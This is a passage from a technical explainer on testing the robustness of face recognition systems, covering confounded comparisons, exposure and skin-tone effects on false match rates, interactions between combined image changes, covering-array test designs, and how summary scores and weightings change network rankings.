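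For the appearance changes, Kang and colleagues offer different evidence that the altered photographs are realistic. They tested four networks on the artificially aged faces and on real photographs of younger and older people from another collection, AgeDB. The networks scored between 96.1% and 96.6% on the altered photographs and between 94.0% and 97.0% on the real ones. They conclude that the networks behave consistently on both sets.

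This comparison cannot replace a run without edits, because two tests can give similar scores for different reasons. The real photographs show other people and differ in more than age, and the tool itself may cause part of the loss on the altered ones. The similarity is also limited. Every network did 1.5 to 2 points worse on the real younger faces than on the real older ones, but the gap between the two artificial versions was less than 0.3 points. The AgeDB scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a small sample. With 200 pairs, for example, a gap of 1.5 points would be three pairs.

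### Checking what the levels contain

Even when the tool works correctly, a level's number may not match the amount of change in the image. The makeup levels in OODFace are five styles: Japanese, Korean, retro, flashy and smoky eyes. OODFace describes them as increasingly disruptive, but AdaFace did best on the fifth. The styles are separate conditions, so an average over them depends on which ones the tester included.

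The saturation levels have a similar problem. The settings are 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5 and 20, where a higher number means stronger colour. The first two levels remove colour and the last three add it, so a single saturation score combines opposite changes. A tester checking whether a network handles nearly grey photographs would need to look at the first two levels separately.

The head rotations show why it is better to measure a change than to rely on its description. The appendix describes the strongest left turn as a full side view, but AdaFace scored only 0.08 points lower on the strongest turn than on the mildest. On CFP's real pairs of frontal and profile photographs, it scored 95.45%, more than 4 points below its LFW score. The generator may have turned the heads much less than described, or the researchers may have turned the heads in both photographs of each pair, so that the two faces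 still pointed the same way. Estimating the head angle in every altered photograph and reporting the difference within each pair would show which explanation is correct.

### Brightness and skin tone

Confounding also makes it hard to explain differences in accuracy between groups of people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes conflicting results on whether darker skin causes higher error rates, as news reports have often said. One study associated darker skin with lower similarity scores for same-person pairs. Another found that African Americans had slightly fewer missed matches than white people but many more false matches. The available image collections are usually not balanced for skin tone or other factors, so the groups may also differ in how they were photographed.

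Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured one such difference, the brightness of the face. They used 127,319 photographs from MORPH, a collection of police-style images from public records, with a frontal pose, a neutral expression, indoor lighting and a grey background. A program located the skin in each photograph and averaged its brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The program left out the eyes, eyebrows, nose and everything below the nose so that makeup, shiny spots and beards would not affect the result.

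The researchers then divided the photographs into five brightness ranges. The darkest 5% were strongly underexposed, the next 10% underexposed, the middle 70% normal, the next 10% overexposed and the brightest 5% strongly overexposed. They labelled each pair by the ranges of its two photographs. They used one match threshold for everyone, set so that one in 10,000 pairs of different Caucasian men produced a false match.

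The table gives the false match rates of ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network. A dash means there were fewer than a million pairs, which the researchers treat as weaker evidence.

| Group | Mean brightness | Both normal | Both strongly underexposed | Both strongly overexposed | One underexposed, one overexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 143.5 | 0.327% | 0.519% | – | 0.136% |
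| African-American men | 138.7 | 0.037% | 0.046% | – | 0.017% |
| Caucasian women | 191.4 | 0.036% | – | 0.101% | – |
| Caucasian men | 188.3 | 0.010% | – | 0.026% | 0.005% |

Within each group, false matches were more common when both faces were very dark or both very bright. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of detail, which leaves less information to distinguish one face from another. They measured how far the skin pixels in a photograph differ from their average brightness, and found that this variation was greatest in the normal range. For Caucasian men, it fell from 34.7 in normal photographs to 25.3 in strongly overexposed ones.

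A large difference in brightness between the two photographs reduced false matches, because it made two strangers look less alike. But it also lowered the similarity scores of same-person pairs, so the system would miss more true matches. A test that reported only false matches could make this condition look like an improvement.

Brightness does not explain most of the difference between groups in this table. When both photographs were in the normal brightness range, the false match rate for African-American women was still 34 times the rate for Caucasian men. Strong under- or overexposure raised the rates within a group by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. However, the normal range is wide, and the groups may still differ in brightness within it, so this comparison does not fully remove the effect of brightness.

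The result also depends on the algorithm. Wu and colleagues tested a commercial system on the same photographs. In the normal range, its false match rate for African-American women was 2.7 times its rate for Caucasian men. Its rate for African-American men was 65% lower than for Caucasian men, whereas ArcFace's rate for African-American men was almost four times its rate for Caucasian men. Someone who tested only one of these systems could draw the wrong conclusion about face recognition.

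Measuring brightness in the photograph doesn't separate skin tone from lighting either, because darker skin produces darker pixels under the same lamp and camera settings. Even if a collection lights everyone identically, the proportion of well-exposed photographs can differ greatly between groups. The researchers found the best accuracy at a brightness of about 160 to 205. About 60% of the photographs of Caucasian people were in this range, compared with 24% of those of African-American men and 28% of those of African-American women. They recommend adjusting the light for each person. Photographing the same people under several light levels would show how much of the remaining gap depends on exposure.

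### Matching pairs on brightness

If new photographs are not possible, a tester can match existing ones. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) did this with same-person pairs from MORPH, using only women to avoid differences in facial hair. The Caucasian women had lower similarity scores than the African-American women, so they were the disadvantaged group here, unlike in the false matches above. The paper measured the gap with d′, which is the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread of the scores.

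They measured the difference in brightness between the two photographs in each pair, then looked for an African-American pair with the same difference as each Caucasian pair. Among the 10,000 matched pairs with the smallest differences, d′ was 24.2% smaller than in the full collection, and among the best 1,000 it was 46.8% smaller. However, this method ignores the brightness itself, so a pair of dark photographs can match a pair of bright ones.

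In another experiment, the researchers looked at how brightness varied across the skin in each photograph. Some had a single common brightness value, and others had two or more. In many of the single-value photographs of Caucasian women, large parts of the face were almost white, which hid facial features. Leaving out all such photographs and keeping only pairs in which at least one photograph had several common values reduced d′ by 57.6%.

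That is the largest reduction from the balanced comparisons, but it comes from selecting a type of photograph that may differ from the others in more than brightness. A third experiment matched the full range of brightness values in the two photographs of a Caucasian pair with those of an African-American pair. This match, the closest of the three, reduced d′ by 27% to 33%. Exposure is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the size of that part depends on the matching method, and none of the methods closed the gap.

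### Facial hair and exposure in Hadrian and Eclipse

*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these remedies in two test sets made from a later version of MORPH. Hadrian is designed to test differences in facial hair, and Eclipse to test differences in exposure. The photographs have grey backgrounds, and the faces are nearly always frontal with neutral expressions, so background, pose and expression vary much less than in photographs from the web.

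Hadrian contains only men. Its same-person pairs show a man clean-shaven in one photograph and with a full beard and moustache in the other, while its different-person pairs show two men with full beards. A program classified the facial hair, and the researchers kept only its high-confidence classifications. They also removed same-person pairs taken more than five years apart, because a man who grew a beard between photographs may also have aged.

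The researchers then checked the pairs by eye. They removed 822 because the facial hair did not match the program's output, and 44 because the identity labels were wrong. Hadrian has 6,000 pairs, divided equally between African-American and Caucasian men, and no photograph appears in more than six of them. Without that limit, a few difficult photographs could greatly affect the score.

Fifteen networks averaged 92.6% on Hadrian and 82.8% on Eclipse. Most had been trained on web photographs, so the errors could have come from an unfamiliar kind of image. To test this, the researchers drew another 6,000 pairs from MORPH without selecting for facial hair or exposure. Every network scored above 99.7% on these pairs, which rules out the source of the photographs as the main cause.

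In Eclipse, each same-person pair combines a dark photograph with a bright one, and each different-person pair has two dark or two bright photographs. The researchers left out men with facial hair, so Eclipse does not also test the effect of facial hair. But they also used a face recognition network to choose the 1,000 most difficult same-person pairs and the 1,000 most difficult different-person pairs for each group, then checked the pairs by eye. The low score therefore reflects both the exposure and the selection of difficult pairs.

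The selection also complicates the comparison between groups. One version of ArcFace scored 95.0% on African-American men, 93.5% on Caucasian men, 73.3% on African-American women and 65.3% on Caucasian women. The researchers started with 7,000 same-person pairs of Caucasian women but only 1,808 of African-American men, and the hardest 1,000 pairs from a larger collection will usually be harder. Collection size cannot fully explain the differences, because African-American men and women started with similar numbers of pairs but scored more than 20 points apart. The researchers also chose the darkest and brightest photographs within each group, so a "bright" photograph may have a different measured brightness in each group.

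Comparing Eclipse with the random pairs from MORPH does not isolate the effect of exposure, because the MORPH pairs have ordinary lighting and were also not selected for difficulty. A closer control would use the same network to pick the hardest pairs from photographs of normal exposure, starting with equal numbers in every group. The difference between results on that set and on Eclipse would be a better estimate of the effect of exposure.

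## Variations that occur together

Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. A test that varies one factor at a time cannot reveal an interaction, because it has no images with both changes. Suppose a system identifies 90% of faces in ordinary photographs, 75% in dim light and 75% when the head is turned. When the head is turned in dim light, it might still identify 70%, if it fails on mostly the same people in both conditions, or only 20%, if it needs good light to make out the few features visible on a turned head. The one-factor test would give the same three scores in either case.

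### Two definitions of interaction

To measure an interaction, a tester needs the accuracy in four conditions: the reference (p₀), each change alone (p_A and p_B) and both together (p_AB). On the probability scale, two changes do not interact if their losses add up:

interaction = p_AB − p_A − p_B + p₀.

On the log-odds scale, the tester replaces each accuracy p with log(p / (1 − p)) and then uses the same formula. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, the number of correct answers for every wrong one. Two changes do not interact on this scale if each multiplies the odds by the same factor with or without the other.

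The two scales can give different answers for the same results:

| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal face | 90% (odds 9) | 75% (odds 3) |
| Turned head | 75% (odds 3) | 50% (odds 1) |

Dim light lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% with a frontal face and from 75% to 50% with a turned head, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.50 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.90 = −0.10. There is no interaction in log-odds, because dim light divides the odds by three in both cases. If accuracy with a turned head in dim light were 60%, the losses would add up exactly on the probability scale, but there would be an interaction in log-odds.

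The probability scale is better for predicting errors in use, because an interaction of −0.10 means 100 more errors per 1,000 images than adding the separate losses would predict. Statistical models generally use log-odds, because any log-odds value corresponds to an accuracy between 0 and 100%, whereas adding losses in accuracy can give impossible predictions. For example, if one change lowers accuracy from 90% to 40% and another lowers it from 90% to 30%, the predicted accuracy with both changes together is −20%.

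A third rule multiplies the accuracies. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), which presents a framework for testing networks under combined changes, gives an example in which accuracies of 90% and 80% under two independent changes lead to a predicted accuracy of 72% under both. The rule leaves out the reference accuracy, which matters little if the system is nearly perfect on unaltered images. However, one of the networks tested in the paper scored only 82.2% on such images. Two harmless changes would each leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but the rule would predict 67.6% under both, so the changes would appear to interact when they do not. Dividing the product by the reference accuracy, p₀, corrects this.

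### A scarf and a light from one side

The AR photographs that Gross and colleagues used include people wearing a scarf, people lit from one side, and people with both. The table compares the measured rank-one rates with the rates expected under the product rule.

| System and light | Scarf | Side light | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceIt, left light | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
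| FaceIt, right light | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| MIT algorithm, left light | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| MIT algorithm, right light | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

With the left light, FaceIt did 4 points worse than predicted by assuming independent losses. But the collection has at most 116 people, so the standard error of the measured rate is at least √(0.73 × 0.27 / 116), or about 0.04. The result is inconclusive because the gap is no larger than one standard error and the prediction is uncertain too. The right light gives a similar gap, but this adds little evidence because the photographs show the same people. The MIT algorithm did better than predicted, again by amounts that could be due to chance.

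These predictions also assume a reference rate of 100%. That assumption has little effect on the product but a large effect on log-odds, which change quickly near 100%. If the reference rate is 97%, the log-odds rule predicts 71% for FaceIt with a scarf and left light, close to the measured 73%. If the reference rate is 99%, the rule predicts 45%, and the two changes together would seem to do much less harm than expected.

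Gross and colleagues warned that changes in lighting could still cause major problems when combined with other changes, such as expression or pose, even though high scores under changed lighting could lead people to consider the problem solved. They called for image collections that cover all realistic combinations.

### Models fitted to many comparisons

Stronger evidence comes from studies of covariates, which are properties of the person, photograph or setting that may affect the result. Researchers at Colorado State University and NIST recorded covariates such as age, glasses and face size for tens of thousands of photograph pairs, then fitted a statistical model to the outcomes. This method can estimate interactions from existing photographs if the combinations occur often enough.

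Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study* used data from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, an earlier US programme. It covered 351 people, with 128 pairs of photographs each, and three algorithms, which gave 134,760 outcomes after some deletions. The researchers removed the only person who wore glasses in the photographs with controlled lighting, because the model could not have separated the effect of glasses from the effect of that person.

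*Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2009) found that verification rates varied more with the covariates than between the two best algorithms. Almost no covariate affected all three algorithms in the same way and to the same degree, so a list of conditions that are hard for one algorithm may not apply to another.

A second study used the 2006 vendor test. Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2007), in *Preliminary Covariate Analysis Results for a Fusion of Three FRVT 2006 Algorithms*, analysed 110,514 comparisons of 345 people, using the combined scores of three leading algorithms. Each comparison paired a photograph in controlled, mugshot-style lighting with one from an uncontrolled indoor or outdoor setting. With two covariates, the model has the form

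log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + αₐ + βB + γⱼ + δₐⱼ + πₚ.

Here p is the expected verification rate, and μ is the overall average. αₐ is the effect of a category, such as gender, and β is the effect of each unit of a measured quantity B, such as the distance between the eyes in pixels. The false accept rate is also a factor, with effect γⱼ. The interaction term δₐⱼ lets the difference between genders change with the false accept rate. It would be zero if gender and the false accept rate did not interact on the log-odds scale.

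The last term, πₚ, is a random effect for each person, which makes this a "mixed-effects" model. There were about 320 comparisons per person, and some people are harder to recognise than others. Without πₚ, the model would treat 320 failures to recognise one such person as 320 independent pieces of evidence.

The important image properties depended on the setting:

| Setting of the new photograph | Range of estimated verification rates | Property to improve first |
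|---|---|---|
| Indoors | From above 0.95 to about 0.70 | Edge density |
| Outdoors | From about 0.90 to about 0.10 | Size of the face |

*Focus on Quality, Predicting FRVT 2006 Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2008) describes an interaction among four variables, apparently the setting, the size of the face in the new photograph, and the edge density of each of the two photographs. Edge density is the amount of sharp contrast within the face, and the study used it as a measure of focus. A test of face size that used only indoor photographs would have underestimated how much size matters outdoors.

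Unexpectedly, photographs with lower edge density matched better, which would mean that blurred photographs are better than sharp ones. Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2008), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 Experiment 4 Covariate Study*, asked whether the measure reflected image quality, something else in the environment or a peculiarity of the algorithms. Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2010), in *FRVT 2006*, found that a change in edge density could move the estimated verification probability from about 0.15 to 0.85, but that the effect was not consistent across algorithms or settings.

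In the later *Covariates & Quality Measures*, Draper, Beveridge and colleagues added the direction of the light to the model and found that edge density was no longer significant. A better measure of focus was not significant either. Light from one side can produce sharp shadow edges on a face, so the effect earlier attributed to edge density was probably a real effect of lighting. Lighting mattered a great deal in uncontrolled photographs, which also supports the warning from Gross and colleagues.

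The best single predictor of success was the date of the photograph. The photographers set up the camera once a day, so the date also identified the place, the background and the approximate lighting. Neither a large statistical model nor a small test can separate properties that always change together. A large model can also give estimates for combinations that appear in no photograph, such as a very small face with very high edge density. The researchers marked the limits of the observed data on their graphs so that readers could see which estimates fall outside them.

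### What success on every subtask leaves unproved

Leibo, Liao and Poggio (2014), in *Subtasks of Unconstrained Face Recognition*, argued for testing factors separately. At the time, the best systems scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but when a system did badly, nobody could tell which aspect of the photographs was responsible. Psychologists had also measured human face recognition with one change at a time, so comparing machines with people required testing machines the same way.

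They therefore rendered 400 artificial faces and made a separate set of images, called a subtask, for each change. In each subtask, a system learned from 4,000 pairs of images. It then judged whether the two images in each of 4,000 new pairs showed the same person, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers also added sets with two changes, because a system could handle each change separately and still fail on a combination. The table shows results for HMAX-C2, a method modelled on the primate visual system.

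| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position | 99.6% |
| Size | 87.5% |
| Head turned sideways | 70.8% |
| Lighting | 94.6% |
| Position and size | 96.5% |
| Position and head turned sideways | 62.7% |
| Head turned sideways and lighting | 58.5% |

The product rule has to account for guessing here, which gives 50% accuracy. An accuracy of 70.8% is 41.6% of the way from guessing to perfect, and 94.6% is 89.2% of the way. Multiplying these two fractions gives 37.1%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68.6%. HMAX-C2 scored 10 points lower than that when the head turned and the light changed together. With 4,000 pairs, the standard error is only about 0.8 points, or somewhat more if results for pairs with the same face are correlated.

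However, HMAX-C2 scored 9 points higher when both position and size changed than when only size changed. Moving a face is unlikely to make size changes easier to handle, so the combined set probably had smaller size changes than the single one. The turned heads and lighting may also have differed between sets, so the 10-point gap may not be purely an interaction. A combined set has to use the same levels of each change as the single sets.

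Background clutter alone explains most of another apparent interaction. HMAX-C2 scored 99.6% when faces moved on a black background and 57.7% when they moved on natural scenes, although two earlier studies had found that it coped well with moving objects on cluttered backgrounds. Leibo and colleagues then varied the background without moving the faces, and even a little clutter greatly reduced its accuracy. Backgrounds of random noise had little effect, so the type of clutter also mattered.

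The subtasks leave out some pairs of changes, combinations of three or more changes, and changes that are hard to describe with a few numbers, such as expression and ageing. A system could pass every subtask and still fail on any of these. Leibo and colleagues therefore recommend using subtasks together with tests on uncontrolled photographs.

### The cost of testing combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of levels. With five factors at four levels each, including the reference level, it has 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, one for each combination. The smaller designs below leave out most of these cells.

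| Design | Cells | Images at 1,000 per cell |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 16 | 16,000 |
| Every pair of changes, other factors at reference | 106 | 106,000 |
| Pairwise covering array | 16 | 16,000 |
| Three-way covering array | 64 | 64,000 |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 1,024,000 |

The second design has the reference cell, 15 cells with one factor changed and 90 with two. It can measure every interaction between two factors, but only while the other three stay at their reference values.

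A pairwise covering array changes several factors in every cell and arranges them so that each pair of levels occurs together at least once. For example, with three factors at two levels, four cells are enough instead of eight:

| Cell | Light | Head | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Frontal | Sharp |
| 2 | Normal | Turned | Blurred |
| 3 | Dim | Frontal | Blurred |
| 4 | Dim | Turned | Sharp |

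An orthogonal array is a set of test conditions that can cover every pair of settings from different factors, such as dim light with a turned head. With five factors at four levels each, any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Each combination needs its own condition, so 16 is the minimum, and an orthogonal array reaches it. Testing one factor at a time also takes 16 conditions, one baseline plus three changes to each of the five factors, but it doesn't cover every pair.

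Both arrays save tests by leaving out some combinations. The small array never tests dim light, a turned head and blur together, and the 16-cell array contains only a quarter of the possible combinations of three levels. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that a system can fail because of a combination larger than the array covers, so testers typically add other methods such as random sampling.

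The other drawback is that the array can reveal a failure without showing its cause. If accuracy drops in cell 4, a tester can't tell whether the reason is the dim light, the turned head or their interaction, because no cell has only one of these changes. To find out, the tester has to run the missing single-change cells.

Testers can also check how many combinations an existing test set contains. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in the set, after dividing continuous factors such as angle into levels. This share can be misleading because it includes pairs in which at most one factor differs from its reference level. In the five-factor example, the one-factor test covers 70 of the 160 pairs of levels (44%), all of them pairs of this kind. *Coverage-Guided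 Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes studies that count combinations of other things, such as active neurons in a network.

The order of digital alterations can also matter. Blur smooths out noise added before it, but not noise added after it. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) therefore counts 30 ordered pairs of six corruptions instead of 15 unordered ones. Its full test has 160 combinations of two to six corruptions, and the networks train only on unaltered images and images with a single corruption. A test that imitates a camera should apply blur before noise, because the lens blurs the picture before the sensor adds noise.

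### Predicting combinations instead of testing them

Arif and colleagues tried to predict the results for larger combinations of changes from tests with one or two changes. Their five tasks included recognising traffic signs, detecting objects on roads and one language task. Three changes with six levels each, counting no change as a level, give 216 combinations: one with no changes, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with three. Skipping the last group removes 58% of the tests.

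They propose checking first whether the changes act independently. For each combination, the tester compares the measured accuracy with the product rule's prediction and calculates

(measured − predicted)² / [predicted × (1 − predicted) / N],

where N is the number of images. The sum over all combinations follows a chi-square distribution if the changes are independent, so an unusually large sum is evidence of an interaction. For FaceIt with a scarf and left light, the value is about 1.0, well below the usual limit of 3.84 for a single comparison. This formula treats the prediction as exact, so it somewhat overstates the evidence for an interaction.

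When changes interact, a product no longer predicts the result well. Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the results with up to two changes, and ran all the combinations to check its predictions. The predicted average for a group of cells was usually close to the measured one. They report an aggregate error below 7% for combinations of three and four changes, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network. The largest error was 10.9 points, in the group where all three changes were at level 3 or higher. The random forest was not trained on any results from that group.

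The method works if combinations of three changes behave much like the pairs the program was given. It cannot reveal a problem that appears only when three changes occur together. A tester who uses it should still run some severe combinations, where a wrong prediction is most likely.

### When averages show no interaction

A test can show no interaction on average even though many individual images fail only under a combination of variations. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about a picture. It altered the picture in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the question in five ways, such as typing errors and extra spaces, each at four levels. Every question had 20 versions with only the picture altered, 20 with only the text altered and 400 with both. The combined versions reused the altered pictures and texts from the single ones.

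Four models answered 1,500 questions in all versions, which gave about 2.6 million answers. The prediction in the table assumes that the average losses from the picture and the text are additive. The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single change.

| Model | Original | One change | Both, predicted | Both, measured | Questions that fail some combination |
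|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.67% | 38.58% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.67% | 66.63% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.29% | 67.28% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.96% | 72.96% | 25.8% |

The losses from individual changes add up almost exactly when the changes are combined, so the averages show almost no interaction on the probability scale. Yet of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, they got more than a quarter wrong under at least one combination. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question had a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were present.

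Averages can hide failures that appear only when the variations are combined, because other questions offset them. If a question fails with the blurred picture and also with the typing errors, the predicted accuracy is reduced twice, but the question can fail only once in the combined version. These overlaps raise the measured accuracy above the prediction, while the new failures lower it. Only a question-by-question comparison can separate the two effects.

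With 400 combinations per question, some failures could be random, so Wan and Wang reran every combination the Qwen models had failed. About 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched group of correct answers became wrong on the rerun. They also reviewed 71 of the failures by hand and confirmed 57 as valid after resolving disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. But the Qwen models failed on about 0.5% or less of the combined versions of these questions, so a user would meet these failures much less often than the last column might suggest.

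Testing only the strongest changes missed many of the affected questions. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations with both changes at the highest level, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at least one other test. This happened partly because the program chose new edits at each level. The strongest typing errors might affect one word and weaker ones another, so a model that passes at level 4 can still fail at level 3.

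Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations per question. They treated the type and level of each of the two changes as separate factors, four in all. A pairwise covering array for these factors needs at least 25 combinations, because there are 25 pairs of types. The figures are the shares of affected questions that each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
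| Random choice | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest changes first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Combinations that most often caused other models to fail | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than testing the strongest changes first. An array includes mild levels as often as severe ones, and it includes only one pair of levels for each pair of types. Covering all pairs of types therefore does not guarantee finding most failures.

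These results come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, tested on combinations of a changed picture and a changed question. Two changes to the same picture could interact differently, since one can directly hide or strengthen the other. The best method in the table also needs complete results from other models. Wan and Wang calculated that collecting those from scratch took between 327,000 and 420,000 model calls, while testing a new model on 300 questions took about 10,000 to 13,000 once the results existed. The method is therefore mainly useful to developers who have already run the full set of combinations on earlier models.

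## Scores, weights and sample sizes

A split test produces more numbers than most readers will compare. ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates for each network, and OODFace's 20 common corruptions give 100 accuracies. Researchers therefore publish a summary score, and the formula they choose can determine which system ranks first.

### Two scores for ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise ImageNet-C in two ways. For a type of corruption c, let E(c) be a network's average error over the five levels, and E₀ its error on the original photographs. Let A(c) and A₀ be the same errors for AlexNet. The corruption error (CE) and its relative form are

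CE(c) = E(c) / A(c)

relative CE(c) = (E(c) − E₀) / (A(c) − A₀).

The mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE are averages over the 15 corruption types. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100% on both.

The two scores can conflict for the same network. The table shows two types of variation for ResNet-50, with its errors calculated from the published CE values.

| Images | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | CE | Relative CE |
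|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.5% | 23.9% | – | – |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57% | 64% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 76.6% | 83% | 108% |

Under impulse noise, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet, so its CE is below 100%. But its error rises by 52.7 points, more than AlexNet's 48.8, so its relative CE is above 100%. Over all 15 types, ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%, a clear improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich still found almost no progress in relative robustness between AlexNet and the ResNet networks.

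A network scores well on mCE if its error rate on altered images is low, whether it is robust or simply good at recognising objects. This makes mCE useful for choosing a network. A network scores well on relative mCE if it loses little accuracy when images are altered. That suits studies of robustness itself, but a useless network can also score well. One that guesses at random is wrong about 99.9% of the time with or without noise, so its relative mCE is zero, which is better than that of any network that loses accuracy.

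Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the types different weights. One point of error under brightness changes counts 1.6 times as much as one point under impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE an ordinary average of the error rates. A different baseline could change the ranking of two networks with different strengths.

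### OODFace's average and relative error

Kang and colleagues use no baseline network. They average a network's accuracy over the five levels of each corruption, then over the 20 corruptions. Their "relative corruption error" is

(accuracy on originals − average accuracy) / accuracy on originals.

This measure divides the loss by the network's own original accuracy, while the relative CE, despite its similar name, divides it by another network's loss.

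AdaFace has the highest average accuracy of the 19 networks on the altered LFW photographs, 95.20%, just ahead of ArcFace with 95.16%. ArcFace has the lowest relative error, which is the share of its original accuracy that a network loses. Its relative error is 4.4% against AdaFace's 4.6%, because it started from 99.50% and AdaFace from 99.83%.

Both formulas make the effect of the alterations look small. AdaFace's error rate rose from 0.17% on the original pairs to 4.80% on the altered ones, about 28 times as high, and ArcFace's rose about tenfold, from 0.50% to 4.84%. Guessing would get half of these pairs right, so even a network that lost all ability to recognise faces would have a relative error of only about 50%.

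### Counting the types

An equally weighted average depends on how finely the tester divides each kind of change. Five of OODFace's 20 corruptions are kinds of noise, so noise makes up a quarter of the average and fog a twentieth. The table shows the averages recalculated with the five kinds of noise counted as one, and then with equal weight for each of OODFace's five groups: lighting and weather, sensor, movement, data and processing, and occlusion.

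| What gets equal weight | AdaFace | ArcFace | TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 corruptions | 95.20% | 95.16% | 94.58% |
| Each of 16 types, with noise as one | 96.69% | 95.66% | 96.32% |
| Each of five groups | 95.72% | 95.28% | 95.21% |

The networks' answers are the same in every row, but their ranking depends on how the types of variation are grouped. ArcFace leads TransFace by 0.58 points in the published average. If noise counts as one type, TransFace leads by 0.66 points, and ArcFace drops from second to fourth of the 19 networks. If the types are averaged in five groups, ArcFace is narrowly ahead again.

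One reason to combine the noises is that ArcFace had the highest accuracy of all 19 networks on each of the five. This suggests that the five tests largely measure the same ability, which the published average counts five times. But the noises have different causes. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, while errors in digital data can cause impulse noise. A tester who expects both may have reason to keep them separate.

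ImageNet-C has the same problem, since seven of its 15 types are noise or blur. A tester can guard against it by choosing the groups before seeing any results and by checking whether another reasonable grouping changes the ranking. If the ranking changes, the average is weak evidence that one system is more robust than the other.

### Equal weights, the worst stratum and expected use

Equal weights are a convention and may not reflect how common each type is. Most places, for example, have less fog than glare. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. But their mCE weights 15 types equally after the adjustment for AlexNet, so it matches that definition only if the types are about equally common.

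The worst-stratum score is the system's lowest accuracy on any stratum. It suits a tester who doesn't know which conditions will occur, or who cannot accept failure in any of them. It also avoids the counting problem, because adding a sixth kind of noise changes the score only if the system does worse on it than on every other stratum. However, the score depends on a single stratum, so it is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use if that stratum contains unrealistically severe changes or images with too little information for anyone to recognise.

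When the tester knows where the system will work, it is better to weight each stratum by its expected share of the images, as in the sorting-line example. Suppose that a company compares faces at an office entrance. It expects ordinary photographs in 70% of comparisons, motion blur in 20% and photographs out of focus in 10%. The expected accuracy is

0.7 × accuracy on originals + 0.2 × accuracy with motion blur + 0.1 × accuracy with defocus blur.

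| Network | Equal weights | Worst corruption | Office entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 95.20% | 86.70% (shot noise) | 97.43% |
| ArcFace | 95.16% | 88.31% (defocus blur) | 97.49% |
| TransFace | 94.58% | 79.20% (salt-and-pepper noise) | 97.97% |
| FaceNet | 92.51% | 76.74% (salt-and-pepper noise) | 98.17% |

Of the 19 networks, AdaFace ranks first with equal weights, ArcFace ranks first when each network is scored on its worst corruption, and FaceNet ranks first at the entrance. FaceNet is only eighth with equal weights, but it scores 94.30% on out-of-focus photographs, at least 5 points more than any other network.

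The company should check how much this choice depends on its guesses. If motion blur stays at 20%, FaceNet beats TransFace only when more than about 7% of the comparisons involve out-of-focus photographs. These accuracies are also averages over five severity levels, so FaceNet's advantage could disappear if most of the blur at the entrance is mild. The company would then need separate weights for each level.

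### Images that the system rejects

Some systems return no answer for a poor image, often because they cannot find a face in it. The accuracy then depends on whether the tester counts these rejections. Kang and colleagues report three figures for each commercial service they tested. These are the results under Gaussian noise:

| Service | Rejected | Correct among the accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
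| Aliyun | 89.96% | 99.17% | 9.95% |
| iFLYTEK | 71.75% | 91.65% | 25.89% |
| Tencent | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% |

Of every 1,000 pairs, Aliyun rejected about 900, judged almost 100 correctly and got about one wrong. It had the highest accuracy of the three services on the pairs it accepted, but the lowest overall. The accepted pairs were probably easier, so its 99.17% accuracy on them can't be assumed to hold for the pairs it rejected.

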